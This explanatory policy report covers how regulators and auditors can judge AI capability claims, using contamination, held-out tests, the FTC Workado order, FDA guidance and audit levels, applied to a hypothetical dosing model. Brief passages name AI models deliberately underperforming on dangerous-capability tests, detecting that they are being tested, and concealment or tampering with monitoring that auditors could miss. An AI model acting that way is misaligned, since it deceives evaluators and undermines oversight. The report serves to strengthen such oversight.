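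The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

### Advice from the international network

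The International Network completed its best-practice document in July 2026. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The document gives outside evaluators voluntary advice on running existing automated tests. It warns that models trained on a benchmark's questions, or even on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen data. It says that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk.

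Its most specific advice concerns a different kind of leak. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance out of a model. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high even if the model has never seen the test. The document calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets:

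| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 questions | Looking at how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the questions | Adjusting prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the questions | The final score only |

These proportions would work badly for the dosing audit. With 400 questions, they leave 80 to 120 for the final score. At 92% accuracy, a 95% interval based on 100 questions extends about 5 points either side, which is too wide for a 3-point margin. A footnote in the document says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. The auditor could tune on 50 questions and keep the other 350 for the final score. If all 400 came from the public test, though, no split can undo earlier exposure.

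The document also suggests using the exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores, since a faulty set-up can make a model perform worse than it should. Five questions can reveal only a gross fault, because a model that is right 80% of the time would still answer all five correctly about a third of the time. And if memorisation inflated the developer's score, a sound test should produce a lower one, so the auditor shouldn't keep adjusting the set-up until the two match.

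The document doesn't cover how to build a new test, how to interpret the results, or how to assess whether a system performs specialist work at a professional level, all of which matter for the dosing claim. It tells evaluators to look for cheating in transcripts, but it doesn't recommend rewriting questions or changing their rules.

Some members have addressed related topics individually. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Singaporean post on testing whole systems instead of models alone, and a Canadian post in favour of being open about methods but withholding sensitive datasets, partly to prevent contamination.

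### What the Workado order requires

A regulator can act on an inflated claim without a special law on AI testing. In its case against Workado, which advertised a 98% accurate detector of AI-written text, the FTC relied on its general power to stop deceptive business practices.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado neither built nor trained the model behind its AI-text detector. Students in Norway built the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, and published it for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised the detector for text from other AI systems too, and said its training had included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

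The students had tested their model properly. They left the training data out of their tests, tried academic and non-academic text, and published the results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text by people and AI | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

The 98.3% therefore came from a held-out test, so a rule that required only unseen test data would not have stopped Workado from advertising it. Workado ran no tests of its own on marketing text and quoted the best published figure.

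 The 53% is easy to misread. An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which is a fair description of how well the detector caught AI-written marketing text, but not of its overall accuracy. If half the non-academic texts were by AI, and both non-academic figures came from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, since (53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5. Accuracy then depends on what customers submit. If 90% of their text were AI-written, it would be

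0.9 × 53.2 + 0.1 × 95.8 ≈ 57%

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, requires the company to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well its detectors work. By the order's definition, qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in quantity and recent enough to support the claim.

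The order doesn't prescribe a particular test, but it lists records that Workado must keep. The same list would serve the dosing company well:

| What Workado must keep records of | What this would mean for the dosing company |
|---|---|
| Test protocols, changes to them, and the reasons for the methods and metrics | Why a dose within 5% counts as correct, and when the company decided this |
| The test data, its sources and its distribution | The 400 questions, with the number for each drug and patient group |
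| How the processing of test data differed from that of training data | Whether anyone removed typing errors and abbreviations from the orders |
| Steps to avoid overlap between training and test data | Searches for copies and reworded versions of the questions |
| Why the test data suit the expected uses | Why the questions resemble orders at the hospitals that buy the model |
| Statistical analyses, including preliminary ones | Scores from earlier runs that the company didn't publish |

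Workado must also keep any tests or complaints that cast doubt on its claims, which makes it harder to run many tests and keep only the favourable ones. The order requires Workado to keep documents about any steps it took to prevent overlap, but does not directly require it to take such steps. Still, a company that took none would struggle to argue that its test met professional standards.

Buyers may never see these records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a further requirement that the company publish a statement of the evidence on its website. The final order still refers to such a provision but doesn't contain one. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint.

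The order lasts at least 20 years, but it binds only Workado and covers only products that detect AI-made content. Other companies are still subject to the general ban on deceptive claims.

### How medical-device regulators treat test data

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that training and test data should be independent, and that developers should consider every source of dependence, including patients, sites and how they collected the data. For example, a model trained on one scan of a patient may do better on another scan of the same patient, even though the images differ. Two dosing orders for the same patient on consecutive days raise the same concern.

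FDA guidance on software that detects disease in radiology images also covers the reuse of test data. It recommends drawing test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time, limiting how often a company uses each case, and logging who has access. The people developing the software should see only summary results. Like the reusable holdout, these controls are meant to prevent overfitting to reused test data.

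This is guidance, so a company can propose another approach. It still matters because many devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale, and the company has to satisfy the reviewers. Some binding rules are also specific. For example, the regulation for one category of image-analysis software requires companies to choose test methods in advance and to include enough cases from important patient groups to estimate performance in each. A similar rule for dosing software would make it hard to hide a sharp drop in performance among patients with impaired kidney function behind a good average.

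The comparison between radiology and dosing products has limits. The maker of a radiology product often trains it on a known collection of scans and can check that no patient appears in both the training and test sets, but the dosing company may have built on a language model whose training data it has never seen. US law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so a dosing product might not need FDA review.

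### Which texts require unseen or rewritten questions

None of these texts requires perturbation or counterfactual tests. Of the voluntary schemes, only NIST's blind-data programme makes unseen data a condition of taking part.

| Text | Legal force | Unseen test questions | Rewritten questions or changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding | Silent | Silent |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Permits, as one way to show internal validity | Permits, through varied test conditions |
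| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Demands independent test data, but not a particular check for overlap | Permits, as evidence of robustness |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | Permits, and lists contamination as a risk | Permits, through sensitivity analyses |
| NIST's AITE programme | Voluntary | Demands | Silent |
| US framework for access before release | Voluntary | Unknown, because the text is secret | Unknown, because the text is secret |
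| International network's best practice | Voluntary | Permits, and recommends private questions to reduce risk | Silent |
| Workado order | Binding on one company | Demands records of steps against overlap, but no particular test | Silent |
| FDA guidance on test data | Advice within a review that many devices must pass | Recommends independent data | Permits |

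## Judging a developer's evidence

Most of these rules and guidelines leave the judgement to whoever reads the developer's file. For the dosing model, that file could hold anything from one public score to a year of hospital records. This table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Statement it supports | What it leaves open | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public score | Version 3.1 got 368 of these 400 questions right | Whether it had seen them, and how it does on others | Transcripts that show copied answers, or mistakes in the answer key |
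| Public score with a contamination check | The same, and a search of named datasets found no copies | Reworded copies, and data that nobody searched | The model recites questions or repeats the answer key's mistakes |
| Rewritten questions, run by the developer | The score falls by no more than a stated amount when wording or numbers change | Practice on similar rewrites, and results the developer left out | A larger drop on an outsider's rewrites |
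| Unseen test, run by an outsider | Accuracy is about this high on the kind of order the outsider sampled | Other hospitals, new rules and rare errors | A leak of the questions, or proof that the outsider tested another version |
| The same, with changed-rule tests, transcripts and access to training data | The accuracy doesn't depend on the shortcuts the auditor looked for | Untested changes, hidden behaviours and the effect on staff | The model ignores a new protocol of the kind tested |
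| Monitored results in use | This version was right this often, in these hospitals, over this period | Other hospitals and patients, and errors nobody noticed | A random check of past orders finds many unrecorded errors |

This ranking assumes that each kind of evidence was gathered well. If a hospital records only the errors its staff happen to notice, a year of use may reveal less than one good unseen test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, using the example of automated driving, that the validity of such records depends on whether the data collection was designed to test the claim. A hospital would need to pick orders at random and have pharmacists check them, whether or not anyone had complained.

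Transcripts can reveal problems besides cheating. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points to specific failures that can make an agent much less useful in practice even as its overall score rises.

### Documents to demand

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's advice to evaluators, recommends that they disclose the purpose of a test, the context of use, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. An official should ask for more, because a developer that wants a sale has a reason to leave things out.

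| Document | Sign of a weak file |
|---|---|
| Written claim, with the task population, conditions of use, accuracy and margin | The claim covers "any adult dosing problem" |
| Dated test plan, with every later change | The margin first appears alongside the results |
| List of every test run, including abandoned ones | The company tried ten kinds of rewrite and reports three |
| Fingerprint of the weights, instructions, software and drug reference | The report names only "the latest model" |
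| Results for each question, with the marking rules | The file contains only averages |
| Training-data records and details of any search | "No contamination found", with no account of what the search could find |
| Complete transcripts, or a sample the official chose | The company picked the examples |
| The auditor's contract | The auditor has no name, or the company could edit the findings |

It is particularly important to check when the developer set the margin. The dosing model failed the paired test with a 3-point margin, but a company that chose 7 points after the test could report a pass from the same data. Changing a test plan is sometimes reasonable, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who do so to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

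If a document is missing, the official can treat whatever it should have shown as unproven, though its absence doesn't prove that the product is bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal led by AVERI, goes a little further and recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable inference when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors already do.

### Good studies that don't join up

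Two studies can each be sound and still not support the claim that a developer makes by combining them. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from law. Vendors advertised AI research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because the tools looked up real documents. A later preregistered study found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

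The dosing company could make a similar mistake with numbers. Suppose one study finds that the model is wrong on 10% of orders, and another finds that pharmacists catch 95% of errors that researchers planted. The company multiplies 10% by the remaining 5% and says only 0.5% of patients would get a wrong dose. That figure is right only if the planted errors were as hard to spot as the model's own, and if pharmacists keep checking carefully once they are used to a tool that is usually right.

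Reynolds recommends checking whether two such studies match in what they examined, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If they don't, the developer needs another study to connect them. Here, the simplest one would be to give pharmacists the model's real answers and count the wrong doses they miss.

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, ask the related question of whether the evidence is enough to settle the decision somebody wants to base on it. Using Tox21, a public collection of chemical toxicity tests, they grouped compounds that had identical results on seven tests. In 97.9% of the groups, the compounds had mixed results on an eighth test, so compounds with the same evidence needed different decisions.

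That figure sounds worse than it is, because one different compound is enough to make a group mixed. Going by the majority in each group gave the wrong decision for only 1.19% of new compounds. But this low error rate is also misleading, because by the researchers' own measure, the seven tests removed only about 15% of the errors that someone would make by always giving the most common answer. If the dosing company advertised 99% accuracy at spotting dangerous orders, that would be misleading in the same way if only 1% of orders were dangerous, because a program that never raised an alarm would also be 99% accurate.

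### Checking claims against the records

Two studies from 2026 suggest that officials should check a file's claims against the underlying records. In one of these, *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) examined records of simulated sales between AI buyers and sellers to see which of 12 kinds of claim an outsider could recalculate. An outsider could recalculate none of them from the final scores, even with transcripts, because these left out information such as the buyer's private valuations and the rules of the experiment. Records that the researchers designed for the purpose were enough for all 12.

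The researchers also tested a way to reveal missing results. The software signed a list of 30 new runs before they began. When the researchers later withheld the record of one run, the checking program reported that it could no longer confirm the set was complete. The record-keeping added 0.021% to the time the model took.

For the dosing test, the company would register all 400 questions and the version before starting. Without such a list, it could drop ten questions that the model got wrong and report 368 out of 390, or 94.4%. The method can't reveal runs that the company never registered, such as a private rehearsal. In the experiment, one operator held all the signing keys, so a real audit would need an outsider to hold some.

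A large amount of evidence can also make a weak report look strong. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write 600 audit reports about passages from AI laws and policies. For some reports, it could use data about the inner workings of another model as well as the passage. Those reports cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence, compared with 3.9 for reports based on notes about the text, but human reviewers scored them lower for tying their claims to the passage (3.25 out of 5, compared with 4.52).

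Yoo then gave the model internal data that belonged to a different case. Of the 60 reports, 39 still scored at least 4 out of 5 for correctness while misusing the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The model could reach the right conclusion by reading the passage, then cite unrelated evidence for that conclusion. A stronger model might do better, and these reports were about policy texts, not capabilities. But an official who uses AI to summarise a developer's file should pick some conclusions at random and trace each one back to the original result.

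### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors outside AI have standard terms for how much confidence a report offers. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial accounts, defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and gives an opinion on whether the claim is materially correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

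For the dosing model, the two conclusions might be:

An assessor giving reasonable assurance would write, "In our opinion, the company's statement of Version 3.1's accuracy is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, the assessor would write, "Based on the work described, we found nothing that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong."

The second sentence has the same weakness as "no contamination found", since its value depends on how hard the auditor looked. The first is not a guarantee either, because, as ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains, auditors can never reduce the risk to zero. The international standard also distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, so 10,000 questions from a leaked test would not make up for the leak.

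*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels for audits of leading AI developers. It gives the cost estimates "with very high uncertainty":

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks, with API access and some internal information | They found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
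| 2. Moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, company documents and staff | They reproduced the company's own test results | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access | The company ran no large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks, with unannounced inspections | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

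The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for leading AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described the third level as very difficult at best and the fourth as infeasible. These audits cover safety and security across a whole company, which is more than a dosing product needs, but the product does need one check from the second level to confirm that the auditors examined the version customers use.

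### Cost, access and independence

The proposed fees could put a small company out of business, but testing a narrow product costs much less. If each order takes half an hour of pharmacists' time at $100 an hour, marking 1,000 orders costs $50,000. The auditor would also have to pay for the rewritten questions and the statistical work. The total may still be too much for a free calculator, but it is reasonable for a product that hospitals will use on thousands of patients.

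Developers also have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access. Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that remote evaluations create opportunities to steal or tamper with a model. They would prefer evaluations on the developer's premises but don't think these are feasible yet, so they recommend secure enclaves and legal safeguards. They answer the objection that the necessary auditing industry doesn't exist yet by saying that regulators can start with the most advanced models and the riskiest uses. Most dosing tests need only black-box access, so the company could give an auditor its training-data records without handing over the weights.

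Independence is harder to secure. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) notes that the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review of AI audits, found that over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor was. However, more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so the review reveals little about how working auditors behave.

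Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor could score 3 for control, but only 1 overall if the evidence consisted of logs that the company could edit.

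Shared components are a concern when one language model marks another's answers, because models from the same family may make the same mistakes. Adding more markers helps less than it seems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They based that figure on assumed inputs rather than real audits, so it is a reason to look for shared weaknesses but not an estimate of how many faults auditors miss.

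Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. This would weaken the link between each auditor and the company it examines, although the industry would still be paying for the audits. For medical products, it seems better for a regulator to charge every applicant a fee and choose the auditor itself.

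### How much proof to require

The right amount of proof depends on what happens if the official is wrong. Suppose approving a good product brings a benefit *B*, approving a bad one causes harm *H*, and rejecting either changes nothing. Approval is worthwhile only if the probability that the claim is true is greater than

*H* / (*H* + *B*)

If a pharmacist checks every dose, the harm from a bad product might be four times the benefit of a good one, and the official would need to be more than 80% sure that the product is good. If the model controls an infusion pump directly, the harm might be 99 times the benefit, and the official would need to be more than 99% sure, so the same evidence could justify the first use but not this one.

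The burden of proof also changes when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a company says its model can't write working malicious software, careless testing favours the company, because poor prompts or missing tools can hide that ability. The auditor should therefore give the model good tools and several attempts. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends testing versions without safety guardrails, to find out what the model could do if the guardrails failed.

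Contamination makes a model with a dangerous ability look more dangerous than it is, just as it makes the dosing model look better than it is. A low score on a leaked test of a dangerous ability is therefore more reassuring than a low score on an unseen one, provided the auditor tried hard to elicit the ability and the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. A developer can't excuse a high score by showing that the model memorised the answers, because instructions for an attack can do harm whether the model remembered them or worked them out.

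A hospital cares how often a model's first answer is right, but an attacker may need only one success. If a model fails all of 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, someone who could check the results would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in another 300 attempts.

### The case against relying on tests before sale

An official could give no weight to tests done before a product goes on sale. The test questions come from the past, the product may detect that it is being tested, and the company can change it the following week. The outcome for patients also depends on how staff use the answers, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. As the legal research tools show, what users get can fall far short of what was advertised. On this view, hospitals should introduce AI products gradually under close supervision, and officials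 should judge the products only by their results in use.

Monitoring can't inform the decision about which products may reach the first patients, because no results from use exist at that point. In the dosing example, rewritten questions exposed the collapse in accuracy for patients with impaired kidney function without harming anyone, whereas monitoring would have found it through wrong doses given to patients. A hospital can also have the model calculate a dose for every real order without anyone acting on the answers. This addresses the complaint that test questions are artificial, but it doesn't show how staff will respond once they see the answers.

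The objection does hold against very broad claims. No practical test could show that a system can solve "any adult dosing problem", so the official should reject that claim whatever the score. For a narrower claim, good tests can justify starting supervised use, and the official should then use monitored results to decide whether it continues.

### A decision on the dosing model

Suppose the file contains the paired and changed-rule results from the earlier examples, and pharmacists found the rewritten questions no harder than the originals. The regulator then appoints an outside team, which draws 1,000 new orders at random from two hospitals that supplied no training data. The orders are all for adult inpatients with normal kidney function and follow the usual dosing rules. Given one attempt at each order, Version 3.1 gets 900 right and makes no dangerous errors.

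| Claim | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 92% of the time for any adult dosing problem | Reject | Nobody tested patients at home or defined which calculations count |
| Correct for 92% of adult inpatients' orders | Reject | Accuracy was 88% on rewritten questions, and 90% on new orders that left out the hardest group |
| No more than 3 points less accurate for patients with impaired kidney function | Reject | Accuracy on rewritten questions was 57.5% for these patients and 91.4% for others |
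| Reliable when a hospital's protocol differs from the usual rule | Reject | Accuracy was 77% with a changed gentamicin rule and 89% with the same rule for an invented drug |
| About 90% accurate at the two hospitals, for adult inpatients with normal kidney function and under the usual rules | Accept, if a pharmacist confirms every dose | The model got 900 of 1,000 new orders right |

The 95% interval for the new test runs from 88.1% to 91.9%, so the advertised 92% is just outside it. The test found no dangerous errors, but the true rate could still be 0.3%, or three a day in a hospital with 1,000 daily orders, so a pharmacist has to confirm every dose.

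Nobody has yet tested how well pharmacists catch this model's mistakes. So for the first three months, one pharmacist should work out each dose without seeing the model's answer, while another reviews that answer as they would in normal use. The hospital can then count the wrong doses the second pharmacist would have let through, before any reach a patient.

The product must also refuse orders for patients whose kidney function is impaired or unknown, and for drugs with an unusual local protocol. The auditor should test those refusals. Before using the product, any other hospital would need a test on at least 400 of its own orders, which would measure accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. To extend the approval to patients with impaired kidney function, the company would have to fix the fault and pass a new test on about 1,000 orders for such patients.

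The approval should last 12 months at most. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that approvals lapse or weaken automatically after a material change, but notes that there is no agreed definition of "material" for AI, so the official has to define it in the approval. A change to the model, its instructions or its settings should suspend the approval until the auditor has tested the new version on new questions. When a hospital changes its protocol for one drug, only that drug needs to come off the approved list until someone retests the model on it.

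Each month, pharmacists should also mark 200 randomly chosen orders without seeing the model's answers. If the model got 30 or more wrong, the hospital would suspend it. At 90% accuracy, this would happen by chance in about one month in 60, but if accuracy fell to 80%, it would happen in about 97% of months. The hospital should also suspend the model immediately if it produces a single dangerous dose, even if the pharmacist catches it, and keep it suspended until the company and the hospital have found the cause.
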